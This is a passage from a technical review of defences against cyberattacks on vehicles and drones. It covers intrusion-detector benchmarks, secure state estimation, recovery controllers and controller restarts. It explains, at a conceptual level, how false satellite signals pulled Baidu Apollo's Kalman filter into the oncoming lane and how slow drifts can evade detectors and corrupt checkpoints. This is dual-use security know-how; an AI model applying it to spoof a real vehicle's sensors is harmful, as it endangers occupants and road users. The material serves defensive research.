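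Published scores for these detectors often look nearly perfect, partly because some tests are too easy. Car-Hacking, one of the most widely used datasets, comes from a Hyundai. According to Koltai and colleagues, its creators recorded the attacks while the car was stationary and the normal traffic while it was moving. A detector could therefore score well by telling a parked car from a moving one. Hegde and colleagues note that a rule flagging unfamiliar identifiers, dominant identifiers or constant data also scores above 99% on every attack in this dataset.

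The ROAD dataset is harder because its targeted attacks reuse legitimate identifiers. *CANMentor* (2026) describes it as about three hours of normal traffic and 30 minutes of attacks. The data comes from a real vehicle that ran on rollers in a laboratory for safety, so it lacks some of the variety of ordinary driving. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) explains that the truck maker Scania generates artificial recordings of attacks because it has too few real ones to train its detectors.

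Koltai and colleagues tested five detectors on seven datasets, training them only on normal traffic. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. One detector scored 89% on a Renault Clio and 30% on an Opel Astra, although the attacks were identical. Two others scored 86% and 88% on artificial data, but only 27% and 31% on recordings from a car driven in the city, in the country and on motorways.

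Scores also depended on the type of attack. The best of three detectors scored 94% against flooding, 51% against replayed messages and 14% against silenced control units. For detectors that produce a score, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on each dataset. A carmaker has no recordings of future attacks to choose a threshold from, so performance on the road would probably be even lower.

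A detector trained on one car can be useless on another. Hegde and colleagues moved a trained detector between four datasets, with a threshold meant to produce 1% false positives, and in every case it flagged all normal traffic in the new dataset as an attack. Between two car models that shared 22 identifiers, it caught 94 to 98% of attacks but also flagged 25 to 47% of normal traffic. Recalibrating on the new car helped in most cases, so carmakers will probably have to recalibrate such detectors for each model, and perhaps again after a software update changes the traffic.

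A direct way to test a detector on unfamiliar attacks is to withhold one type during training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for office-type networks by retraining each detector without one family of attacks, setting the threshold so that 1% of normal traffic causes a false alarm, and measuring how much of the missing family the detector catches. In a related test by Hegde and colleagues on the Hyundai data, a detector fitted to the recording of one attack caught at most 24% of any other attack, and usually almost none.

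Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, doubt that such tests measure the right thing. They reviewed 20 years of attacks that used undisclosed flaws and concluded that in each case the flaw was new but the attacker's behaviour was not. If attacks on cars follow this pattern, most will be of the mildest unforeseen kind, with a new way in and a familiar effect. A detector that covers the familiar effects well would then catch many of them. However, the two largest collections they used are lists of exploited software vulnerabilities, which leave out attacks such as sound aimed at a gyroscope and so were very unlikely to show any other pattern.

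Attackers may also adapt to a learned detector. Hossain and Moriano tested five detectors on the ROAD data against an attacker who adjusts message contents to avoid detection, and all five missed many more attacks than they did without these adjustments. These detectors had learned from labelled examples of attacks, so the result may not fully apply to detectors that learn only from normal traffic.

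### Attacks without a trace and harmless surprises

A detector of this kind can respond only to attacks that leave a physical or statistical trace in the data it monitors. An attacker who places ordinary objects to make a car brake creates no false reading to detect. An altered road sign that misleads the camera software may also cause no discrepancy in the car's motion.

Rare but legitimate events also produce unusual sensor readings. On ice, the wheels may spin faster than the car is moving. A burst tyre changes how the car responds to steering, and a satellite position can jump when the car comes out of a tunnel. *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a general overview, distinguishes outliers, which are rare but possible values, from anomalies, which are values that should not exist. The distinction is sensible, but both can produce the same large residual. Engineers can add more rare events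 to the model of normal driving, but each addition widens the range of false readings that an attacker can pass off as normal.

A large residual also does not identify the faulty part. When the wheels show 20 metres and the satellite receiver shows 26, the wheels could be slipping or the satellite signal could be false, and the car needs other evidence to decide which to trust.

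## Finding the true state when some sensors are compromised

A third measurement can settle a disagreement between two sensors. Suppose a car has three separate speed sensors, which read 20.1, 19.9 and 35 m/s. The average, 25 m/s, is far from all three readings. The median, or middle value, is 20.1 m/s. If an attacker controls only the third sensor, the median stays between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s whatever that sensor reports. If the attacker controls two sensors and sets both to 35 m/s, the median is 35 m/s and the one correct reading appears to be wrong.

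Secure state estimation extends this idea to a vehicle's full state, such as its position, speed and heading. It assumes that at most *s* sensors are compromised, but nothing about which ones they are or what they report. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, allow the false values to be any numbers, because an attacker has no reason to follow a statistical pattern. The approach therefore suits unforeseen attacks, since a new way to falsify sensor readings makes no difference unless it compromises more than *s* sensors.

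A secure estimator also saves time. A residual-based alarm goes off only after enough evidence has accumulated, whereas a secure estimator runs continuously and can give a usable state from the first false reading. Detection and diagnosis then take only as long as the computation. The theory requires the set of compromised sensors to stay the same while the estimator collects its data. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if an attacker needs much longer to take over a sensor than the estimator needs to run.

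### The 2*s* condition

Most sensors measure only part of the state. A satellite receiver gives a vehicle's position and, from successive positions, its speed. A wheel sensor gives the speed, but it gives the position only if the starting point is known. Engineers call a state observable from a set of sensors if the sensors' readings over a short period, together with the known commands, are consistent with only one state.

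An algorithm can always recover the state of a linear system despite *s* compromised sensors if and only if the state remains observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states the result in this form. Fawzi and colleagues had proved the equivalent condition that any two different states must produce different readings in more than 2*s* sensors. The same rule applies to error-correcting codes, where any two valid messages must differ in more than 2*s* places for a receiver to correct *s* errors.

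The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two different states, A and B, could each explain the readings with at most *s* sensors reporting false values. The false sensors may differ between the two cases, but together they number at most 2*s*. The readings from the remaining sensors fit both A and B, so the state is not observable from them, which contradicts the condition.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose the readings from all sensors outside some group of 2*s* fit both A and B. If A is true, an attacker can take over half of that group and make those sensors report what they would show in B. The car then has *s* sensors supporting A and *s* supporting B, and no algorithm can tell which half is compromised.

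No method can therefore guarantee the right answer once half the sensors are compromised. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of compromised sensors below half. "Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen coefficients would almost certainly have this property. A vehicle may tolerate fewer, because its coefficients are not random. A wheel sensor, for example, gives no information about absolute position.

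*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) describes a test on a modelled small ground robot with one satellite receiver and two wheel sensors. The estimator tracked the robot's position and speed while an attacker falsified one wheel sensor or the other. However, only the receiver measured position, so the wheel sensors could not have corrected a constant error in its readings. The robot could therefore tolerate one compromised wheel sensor but not a compromised receiver. Waiting longer would not have helped, because in a linear system with *n* state variables, the number of compromised sensors that can be corrected for stops growing after *n* samples.

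### Searching for the correct sensors

The obvious way to find the state is to leave out each possible group of *s* sensors in turn and check whether a single state fits the rest. This means trying 66 groups if two of 12 sensors are compromised, but about four quadrillion if 20 of 60 are. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every large case quickly unless P equals NP. Checking whether a design meets the 2*s* condition is also hard in a similar sense.

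The problem becomes easy if at least 2*s* + 1 sensors can observe each of the system's modes, the basic patterns of motion that make up its behaviour, because an algorithm can then solve a small problem for each mode. A car uses so few sensors to estimate its state that an algorithm can often try every group of them anyway, so the difficulty matters more for power grids.

One shortcut is to minimise the total size of the disagreements between the sensors and the estimated state, instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For the three speed sensors, this gives the median. The calculation is fast, but it needs a stricter condition. For any two different states, no group of *s* sensors may account for half or more of the total difference in the readings. The shortcut gave wrong answers in several cases when Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues tested it.

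Their own solver solves the exact problem but learns from failed guesses. It assumes a set of sensors is correct and looks for a state that fits them all. If no state fits, it searches for a small group within the set whose readings contradict each other. At least one sensor in that group must be compromised, so the solver can rule out every later guess that treats the whole group as correct. This cut the number of guesses by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with a version that learned only that the whole set had failed. A further rule, which looks for sensors that agree closely, raised the factor to 75.

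Real sensors are also noisy, and an attacker can hide a small false value in the noise. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the state estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the noise level. Unlike the limit from a cumulative-sum detector, this limit does not grow as the attack continues, because the correct sensors still restrict how far the estimate can be from the true state. But the multiple can be large if those sensors measure part of the state only weakly.

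### Counting independent sensors on a car

The 2*s* condition depends on the number of compromised sensors, but one attack can compromise several. Shen and colleagues explain that in satellite spoofing, the attacker transmits a false signal stronger than the real one, and the receiver locks onto it. If a car has several receivers, they may all lock onto the false signal.

Suppose a car takes the median of five position estimates, three from satellite receivers, one from lidar and one from a camera. The median can tolerate two compromised sensors, but a single false satellite signal can compromise all three receivers and move the median to the attacker's chosen position. With only one receiver, the median of the three estimates would have stayed close to the true position. The extra receivers protect the car against a broken receiver but make it more vulnerable to a false signal.

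This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several redundant parts fail at once. The three receivers should count as one sensor for the 2*s* condition, and so should different sensors whose data passes through one computer that an attacker may control. Replicated computers with identical software raise a similar problem. A virtual sensor, which predicts a reading from a model, adds no independent evidence if the prediction depends on the same compromised measurements.

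Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to compromise together. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, lists separate attacks for each sensor type, including false lidar obstacles, misleading camera images and jammed radar. It recommends using redundant sensors of different types and checking that their results agree.

A simple vote does not work across different types of sensor, however, because a camera image, a radar or lidar distance and an inertial unit's acceleration are different quantities. The car needs a model that converts them into comparable estimates and allows for their different errors. Rain, fog or an outdated map can degrade a lidar position, and reflected signals can degrade a satellite position. Errors in an inertial estimate build up over time. The more disagreement the car tolerates to allow for these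 errors, the further an attacker can shift an estimate without being detected.

Accurate sensor data can also mislead a vehicle if it arrives late. At 30 m/s, a position reading delayed by 50 milliseconds is off by 1.5 metres. *Systemization of Knowledge* warns that interference with the timing of sensor data can destabilise a vehicle's path.

### How false signals misled Apollo's sensor fusion

Carmakers usually combine sensor readings using methods designed for accuracy, not for withstanding arbitrary false values. Baidu's Apollo, the self-driving system that Shen and colleagues attacked with false satellite positions, uses a Kalman filter. They surveyed 18 recent localisation papers from leading robotics conferences, and 14 used the same type of method.

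A Kalman filter predicts the car's position from its inertial measurements, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new satellite or lidar position. In one dimension, the fraction of the distance it moves is *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the squared uncertainty of the prediction and *R* is that of the measurement. A separate test discards any measurement whose squared distance from the prediction, divided by *P* + *R*, exceeds a threshold, usually 3.84.

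Suppose a false satellite position is 0.5 metres from the prediction and has an apparent uncertainty of 0.2 metres. If the prediction's uncertainty is 0.1 metres, the test gives 5, and the filter discards the false position. If the prediction's uncertainty is 0.4 metres, the test gives 1.25, and the filter accepts the false position and moves its estimate by 0.4 metres.

This helps explain why the attack on Apollo succeeded only when the filter's estimate was uncertain. Once the false signal had pulled the estimate far enough, the filter began to reject the other sensors' accurate data as outliers. In at least 91.3% of attempts, the attack moved the estimate far enough, typically 2.4 metres or more, to put the car in the oncoming lane. Success rates changed by less than 4% when the researchers took the car's steering response into account.

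A better filter might resist longer, but Apollo has a more basic limit because its sensors fail the 2*s* condition even for *s* = 1. The satellite receiver and lidar measure absolute position, while the inertial unit measures only changes, so removing the first two leaves the position unobservable. The inertial unit can expose a sudden jump, but if the satellite and lidar positions drift apart slowly, its errors may be too large to show which is right.

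A camera that measures the distance to the lane markings could provide a third estimate of the car's sideways position. According to Shen and colleagues, though, the perception software in such systems was designed only to detect obstacles, and only the localisation software checked whether the car was leaving the road. Cameras the car already has might therefore provide some of the missing redundancy.

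### One object that misleads two types of sensor

Fusion is also meant to protect the software that detects other objects, because an attacker is assumed to be unable to mislead all the sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with a 3D-printed object whose shape misled both camera and lidar detection. The attack worked from different vehicle positions and against other fusion algorithms. The two sensors use different physics, but both were observing the same object, so changing its shape was enough to defeat both.

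*Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that fusion makes a unified attack harder, but cites evidence that disturbing one type of sensor can mislead a detector that combines several. This may be because such detectors blend their inputs, more like an average than a median. The objects designed in *Agent-OBJ* misled both camera-only and camera–lidar detectors from varied viewpoints. These experiments show that fusion can fail, but not how often it would fail on the road.

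### Staying safe with several possible states

Many vehicles have too few independent sensors to meet the 2*s* condition. A better controller does not fully solve this problem. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a controller can stabilise a linear system despite attacks on its sensors, the sensors must also be good enough to recover the state. But keeping a vehicle within safe limits does not always require sensors that good.

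Tan, Ong and colleagues (*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, 2024) calculate every state that could explain the readings and look for a command that is safe in all of them. For example, a car that may be either 0.5 metres left or 0.3 metres right of the lane's centre can keep going straight for now in either case. If at most *s* sensors are compromised, the number of possible states is finite as long as the state remains observable after any *s* sensors are removed. Full recovery requires the state to remain observable after any 2*s* are removed.

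Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real quadrotor in *Secure Safety Filter*. The drone used two sets of position and speed readings to fly a square path inside a boundary three metres from the centre on each side. They falsified one position reading in four ways: freezing it, adding noise, scaling it down or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the permitted area in every case except added noise. The new filter restored safety in all four cases.

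After the shift, the drone kept further from one side of the area than necessary, probably because the measured speeds could not show which of two positions was right, so the filter had to keep both inside the boundary. A frozen position is implausible if the drone is moving, but two positions that stay 1.5 metres apart both fit the measured speeds.

The experiment was an easier test than a real attack would be. The second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, so the two had no independent errors, and the researchers changed the data in software instead of interfering with a physical sensor.

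Most vehicles are also nonlinear. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2*s* condition to them. Suppose that, without an attack, the sensors left after removing any 2*s* can locate the vehicle to within 0.1 metres. Then, with up to *s* sensors compromised, the estimate is within 0.4 metres of its true position, though the error may grow as the algorithm projects the estimate forward to the present.

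A simulated wheeled vehicle had five sensors, two of which reported a false but physically plausible path. Without the protective filter, the remote controller followed the false path and the vehicle left its permitted band, but with the filter the vehicle stayed inside. Any three of the sensors could determine the vehicle's state unless it stood still or kept moving exactly along one of the coordinate axes. The protection can therefore weaken when a vehicle stops.

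*Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) covers another class of nonlinear systems, with measurements that arrive at irregular intervals. Its estimator works if more than half the outputs are free of attack. It was tested in simulations of a power distribution network, not a vehicle.

Sometimes no command is safe in every possible state. In the drone experiments, the fallback was zero velocity. If a car would need to steer left in one possible position and right in the other, it may have to brake, and how dangerous that is depends on the traffic behind it.

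## Controlling the vehicle after a sensor attack is detected

When a car's remaining sensors cannot show where it is, it can still steer for a short time by calculating its position. Its computer can estimate the current position from the recorded position before the attack, a log of every command since then, and a model of how the car responds. It can then plan a path to somewhere safe. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* defines recovery as returning a machine's physical state to a target condition, such as standing still on the road shoulder.

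After an alarm, a full recovery takes four steps:

1. Discard the sensor data recorded since the attack probably began.
2. Take the last trusted record of the vehicle's state, which engineers call a checkpoint, and calculate the present state from it.
3. Calculate how long the vehicle will stay safe.
4. Steer it into a target set, meaning a range of acceptable states, before that time runs out.

### Checkpoints and virtual sensors

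An alarm comes some time after the attack begins, so the newest records may already be false. Suppose a detector takes at most two seconds to notice an attack. If the alarm sounds ten seconds into a journey, the records made after second eight are suspect, and the newest trustworthy checkpoint is from second eight. A checkpointing system therefore waits two seconds before trusting each record.

The computer estimates the vehicle's present state by applying the logged commands to the state stored at the checkpoint, one control step at a time. Many of those commands were wrong because the controller was reacting to false data, but the calculation still works because the wheels and motors carried them out, as long as the attacker has not also interfered with that hardware. After the alarm, a virtual sensor continues the calculation and gives the controller predicted readings in place of the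 false ones.

The method fails if the attack began earlier than the system assumes, because the checkpoint then also contains false data. The survey describes one study as the first to address how to estimate when an attack began.

### How quickly predictions go wrong

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead on a road that slopes slightly to one side. The slope gives the car a sideways acceleration of 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity, which the model leaves out. The virtual sensor shows the car in the middle of its lane, so the controller does not correct the steering, and after *t* seconds the car is ½ × 0.1 × *t*² metres off centre.

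A recovery system cannot measure this error, but it can calculate how large the error might be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, prove that after *k* steps it is at most

*ε* × (1 + |*A*| + |*A*|² + … + |*A*|^(*k*−1))

Here *ε* is the largest error the model can make in one step, and |*A*| measures how much a step can magnify an existing error. For a simple model of position and speed that runs 50 times a second, |*A*| is 1.02, because a speed error of 1 m/s adds 0.02 metres to the position error at every step. The slope changes the car's sideways speed by 0.002 m/s per step, so *ε* is 0.002.

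| Time without a real measurement | Actual error | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.05 m | 0.17 m |
| 2 s | 0.20 m | 0.62 m |
| 3 s | 0.45 m | 1.85 m |
| 4 s | 0.80 m | 5.15 m |

With 0.9 metres to spare on each side, the car reaches the lane line after 4.2 seconds. The guarantee lasts only 2.3 seconds because it has to cover every possible error of this size, not just the one the slope causes. A model four times as accurate would double the time the car takes to reach the line but extend the guarantee only to about 3.6 seconds.

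Burbano and colleagues therefore consider virtual sensors suitable only for a short time, unless enough other sensors are still trustworthy. If a car were on a motorway, a remote operator would probably take longer than four seconds to respond, so the car would have to use that time to reach a safe place by itself.

### Why an ordinary controller overcorrects

Drones and many other machines use a PID controller. It calculates each command from the current error (the gap between the desired and measured state), the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing.

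Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane when an attacker freezes its position reading at half a metre left of centre. The controller steers right. The reading doesn't change, so the accumulated error grows and the controller steers harder. After 1.5 seconds, it has reached 0.75 metre-seconds. If a virtual sensor now replaces the frozen reading with the true position, the accumulated error remains and keeps pushing the car to the right. Unless the engineers have designed the controller to reset it, it disappears only after an equal error in the other direction, such as half a metre too far right for another 1.5 seconds.

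Correct data alone may not be enough for a vehicle to recover from an attack. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) tested this on simulated drones and rovers by giving the ordinary controller a rebuilt estimate of the vehicle's state during attacks. The vehicle recovered in 45.8% of 1,200 missions, compared with 92.1% when a controller trained for recovery used the same kind of estimate. In one failure, a drone receiving a false satellite signal could not hold its altitude of 20 metres and crashed. *SpecGuard* attributes this to the ordinary controller's tendency to overcompensate.

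### Shallow and deep recovery

The survey of recovery methods uses this distinction to sort 30 papers from 2014 to 2023. Sixteen describe shallow recovery, which repairs or replaces the data and does not need a separate controller. Twelve describe deep recovery, in which a dedicated recovery controller takes over. The other two address related questions, such as how to infer the attacker's goal.

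One shallow method compares a car's four wheel-speed sensors, which should agree on a straight road, and gives less weight to any that differs from the rest. Others predict the missing readings, either from equations of motion or with a neural network trained on normal operation. Shallow methods are easier to add to an existing vehicle. According to the survey, deep recovery is sounder because it deliberately steers the machine back to a normal state. The *SpecGuard* experiment supports this, at least for drones and rovers.

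Burbano and colleagues classify 14 recovery methods, published between 2011 and 2022, by mechanism. Five switch to a separate controller, four use virtual sensors, four restart the controller, and three rely on spare devices. Three other mechanisms appear in one paper each: blocking dangerous commands, limiting what the actuators can do, and running copies of the controller on different types of processor. Some methods combine several mechanisms. Eight of the 14 deal with attacks on sensors, but only two with attacks on actuators.

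### Recovery before a deadline

Zhang and colleagues published a deep recovery method in 2020 that calculates the time limit for recovery. It rebuilds the vehicle's current state as a range of possible values wide enough to cover the model's errors. It then works out every state the vehicle could be in at each future control step. The recovery deadline is the last step before the vehicle could be in an unsafe state.

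Next, the method looks for a series of commands that brings the vehicle into the target set by the deadline without entering unsafe states. If the model is linear and straight boundaries enclose the safe and target sets, this search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. To allow for errors, the method plans within smaller sets than the real ones. In one test, the safe range was −2.75 to 2.75 and the method used −2.7 to 2.7.

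The target set must also contain only states that the vehicle can hold with a constant command. A vehicle that arrives early can then stay there, so the method saves time by checking only plans that last exactly until the deadline.

The researchers simulated a turning vehicle, an electrical circuit, a motor, an aircraft's pitch control and a quadrotor drone. They attacked each system in three ways, by changing the sensor readings, delaying them and replaying old ones. The method recovered the system in all 15 cases. The calculation took between 0.7 and 11 milliseconds and the control steps lasted 20 or 100 milliseconds, so the calculation could generally finish before the next command was due.

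In the first test on the turning vehicle, the attack falsified the difference in speed between the left and right wheels. The alarm came 1.6 seconds after the attack began, three control steps (0.06 seconds) before the deadline. The new method met the deadline, but an earlier method that kept the ordinary controller did not. Detection took over 96% of the available time, so a slightly slower alarm would have left no time for any plan.

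The guarantee holds only if the system has a good estimate of when the attack began, applies the plan immediately and has a model as accurate as it assumes. It also does not ensure that a plan exists. If the vehicle is already at the edge of the safe set, the deadline is immediate and recovery fails. The experiments used preset detection times, between 1.1 and 4 seconds after the attack began, so the results do not show how the method would work with a real detector.

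### Finding out which sensors are false

The 2020 method discards all sensor data after an alarm, even if only one sensor is giving false readings. Its successor, which uses a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) to produce smoother movements, does the same. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) falsified a real drone's satellite position and acceleration readings during take-off. With all sensor data discarded, the LQR controller had no measurement of the drone's height, so it took the drone to 18 metres instead of ten. After a second attack during landing, the drone came down 15 metres from its destination.

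Their own system, DeLorean, first identifies which sensors are giving false readings and replaces only those readings. For each quantity, such as position or tilt, it measures the jump from one reading to the next. If two successive jumps exceed a threshold, it treats the corresponding sensor's readings as false. The threshold is the median jump in normal missions plus three standard deviations. In the same kind of flight, with attacks on the same two sensors, the drone strayed by at most 1.5 metres during take-off and landed at its destination.

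The team compared four methods on simulated drones and rovers, running 100 missions per method on each vehicle. One was PID-Piper, which some of the same researchers published in 2021. It uses machine learning to calculate safe actuator commands during an attack, so the vehicle does not have to follow the ordinary controller's overcorrections. The table shows the share of missions that ended within ten metres of the destination without a crash or stall.

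| Types of sensor attacked | Virtual sensors, ordinary controller | PID-Piper | LQR, all sensors discarded | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

PID-Piper was as good as DeLorean against attacks on one type of sensor but nearly useless against attacks on more than one. Its model always has some error, which grows when more of the readings are false. With one type of sensor giving false readings, DeLorean lengthened missions by only 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for LQR. Its advantage over LQR disappears when all five types give false readings, because it has no trustworthy readings left to use.

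DeLorean also worked on three real drones and a real rover. All missions succeeded with up to three types of sensor under attack, and 80% succeeded with all five under attack, without any crashes. As in most research of this kind, the team changed the sensor readings in software instead of transmitting false signals.

Slow attacks are harder for DeLorean. A false satellite position could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so DeLorean stored checkpoints in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. A longer window makes the checkpoint more likely to be genuine, but also older. If only a 15-second-old checkpoint were available, the unmodelled slope in the earlier example would produce an error of about 11 metres. Attackers can also spread a slow attack over several windows. In one simulation, a gradually growing false reading moved a drone 3.28 metres off its path and corrupted the stored checkpoints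 before the detector raised an alarm. DeLorean still recovered the drone because the error was small for a drone flying at 20 metres, but the same error in a car would be almost the full width of a lane.

It is also unclear how the diagnosis would identify a smooth drift in the vehicle's satellite-navigation position. The thresholds for jumps in position were between 2.5 and 6.5 metres, and a slow drift might never produce a jump that large.

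### Recovery that follows the mission's rules

A drone can avoid crashing and still end up somewhere dangerous. In one of the *SpecGuard* simulations, an attack on the gyroscope sent a drone into a dive. An earlier recovery method prevented the crash but then kept the drone at 15 metres, below the 25-metre minimum in its instructions. The drone might have hit a tall building in its path.

SpecGuard trains its recovery controller to follow 12 rules of the kind that drone operators already set. For example, the drone must stay at least five metres from obstacles and within ten metres of its planned path, and land at no more than 0.5 m/s. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries many actions in simulation and receives a reward based on how well the vehicle keeps each rule. A drone six metres from a wall is still within the rule but close to breaking it, and a graded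 reward lets the controller learn to turn away early. A controller trained with a pass-or-fail reward broke rules in about 25% of cases even when there was no attack, while the one trained with the graded reward broke none in 500 missions.

Dash and colleagues compared SpecGuard with five earlier methods, in 1,200 simulated missions each, during attacks that falsified the readings of one type of sensor by a large amount. Of the rule violations that the attacks would have caused without a defense, 13.5% still occurred with SpecGuard, compared with 67 to 79% with the earlier methods. SpecGuard recovered in 92.1% of missions, and the others in 37.5 to 46%. Vehicles using SpecGuard did not collide with anything, even when they failed to reach the destination. Slower attacks, designed to avoid detection, reduced SpecGuard's recovery rate to 90.4%.

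In SpecGuard's evaluation, DeLorean was among the best of the earlier methods but recovered in only about 46% of missions. It had completed every mission in its own evaluation when one type of sensor gave false readings, but those missions had no obstacles in the vehicle's path and counted as successful if the vehicle ended within ten metres of the destination. SpecGuard's missions included dense city districts and had a five-metre limit, and 81% of DeLorean's failures in them were collisions. The *SpecGuard* paper also describes DeLorean as using the ordinary controller, whereas the DeLorean paper pairs it with the LQR controller, so the comparison may understate DeLorean's performance.

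SpecGuard also worked on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each. The drone recovered in 90% of missions and the rover in all of them, again without collisions. But the method has no mathematical guarantee, and the main tests attacked only one type of sensor at a time. Falsifying satellite position and gyroscope readings together raised the violation rate to 24%.

### Choosing the most likely route to safety

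Methods that guarantee success, by contrast, can fail to produce any plan. They assume that every disturbance stays below a fixed limit, and if that limit is set high to be cautious, the deadline becomes so short that no plan can meet it. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that looks for the plan most likely to succeed.

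Suppose the target is a strip of road shoulder two metres wide, and the method can aim for its centre. If the standard deviation of the car's predicted position on arrival is half a metre, the car has a 95% chance of ending up in the strip. If a slower route increases the standard deviation to one metre, the chance falls to 68%. On a faster route, the car may not be able to reach the centre. The method calculates the best achievable chance for each possible number of steps and chooses the number with the highest chance. It applies only the first command, then updates its linear model and plans again, which helps it follow the nonlinear behaviour of real vehicles.

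The team tested a simulated drone, a simulated road car, a small robot car and several simpler simulated systems. For the two cars, the attack pushed the car into the oncoming lane, and the target was the shoulder. The table shows how often the vehicle ended up in its target set under each method. None of the methods used sensor data after the alarm.

| System | Virtual sensors | LQR | Most likely route |
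|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Simulated road car | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Small robot car | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Linear systems | 55% | 54% | 88% |

For the robot car, the LQR method found no feasible plan and left the car in the wrong lane. The virtual sensors' predictions wrongly indicated that the vehicle had reached its target. All the results for the three vehicles are multiples of 20%, which suggests few runs, but the advantage for the two cars is large.

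In these tests the alarm came 1.5 seconds after the attack began, but even a gentle swerve takes a car out of its lane in about 1.3 seconds, as calculated earlier. A recovery controller that starts this late can shorten the time the car spends in the oncoming lane, but it cannot keep the car out of that lane. The controller also needs a suitable place to steer the car. The researchers specified the shoulder in advance, but on a real road another part of the system would have to check that the shoulder was clear.

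### Criticisms of the evidence

The contradictory results for DeLorean illustrate Burbano and colleagues' complaint that earlier work had no common measure of success. The newer papers also lack one, so a carmaker could not use their success rates to choose between methods. Depending on the paper, a recovery counts as successful if the vehicle ends within ten metres of its destination, within five metres, or inside a target strip. The LQR method succeeded in at least 82% of missions by the ten-metre measure and in none of the car tests by the target-strip measure.

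In the review's table, only the 2020 linear method covers both safety and liveness, and it does so only if the target set is the original destination. SpecGuard does better because its evaluation measures both rule violations and completed missions. The most-likely-route method deliberately abandons the journey to get the vehicle to safety.

The review also noted a reliance on linear models, which the newer work only partly overcomes. SpecGuard learns from realistic simulations rather than using a linear model, but it has no proof. The most-likely-route method updates its linear model at every step, which worked well in the tests, but its proof applies to a linear system whose target is a strip.

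Only three of the 11 alarm-triggered methods in the review's table clearly considered false alarms. Dash and colleagues tested DeLorean in simulated wind without any attack, and its separate diagnosis step rejected most of the detector's false alarms. Recovery started unnecessarily in one mission, compared with three or four for simpler forms of diagnosis, though each method was tested in only 20 missions. The SpecGuard team deliberately triggered false alarms in the 500 simulated missions without an attack, and the controller still broke no rules. These results are encouraging for drones, but a car that moves to the shoulder unnecessarily in heavy traffic could be in much more danger than a drone that makes an unnecessary correction in open air.

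None of the four papers on these recovery systems reports a test on a full-size road vehicle. Their physical tests used drones, small rovers and a small robot car, and the closest to a road test was a car in a driving simulator. A final error of five or ten metres counts as success for a drone but could put a road car in a ditch or in oncoming traffic. The car's tyres may also be close to their grip limit during an emergency manoeuvre, where a model fitted to normal driving is least reliable.

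According to the survey, every recovery paper it covers also assumes that the recovery software is safe from attack. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker can only send false signals to the sensors from outside. But an attacker who has malicious code on the vehicle's main computer could alter the checkpoints, falsify the command log or prevent the recovery controller from taking over.

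## Recovering from compromised onboard computers

The simplest way to remove malicious code from a vehicle's main computer is to restart the computer from a clean copy of its software. This works even if nobody knows how the attacker got in. But the computer can't control the vehicle while it restarts, and the vehicle keeps moving.

### Coasting through a restart

Inertia makes short restarts tolerable. Suppose a car's wheels are slightly turned when its steering computer restarts, so that the car accelerates sideways at 1 m/s². It moves sideways 0.2 millimetres in 20 milliseconds, about eight centimetres in 390 milliseconds, and over 1.1 metres in 1.5 seconds, which takes it out of its lane. The experiments described below involved restarts of all three lengths.

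A restart also erases the computer's memory, including its estimates of speed and tilt. The sensors can supply most of this information again within moments. Some data is harder to replace. For example, a drone's sensors can be calibrated only on the ground.

### Restarts at fixed intervals

In *YOLO*, Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues propose restarting a controller every few seconds or faster, a proactive defence that needs no detector. The attacker has to break into the software and then push the vehicle into danger before the next restart.

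Some break-ins are slow because the attacker has to guess where parts of the program sit in memory. The fastest recorded attack of one such type took 29 seconds on a 1.8 GHz processor, and Arroyo and colleagues estimate that it would take over four minutes on a typical microcontroller, a small processor that many vehicles use. Frequent restarts would prevent this type of attack. Other break-ins are almost instant, and then only the vehicle's inertia limits the damage.

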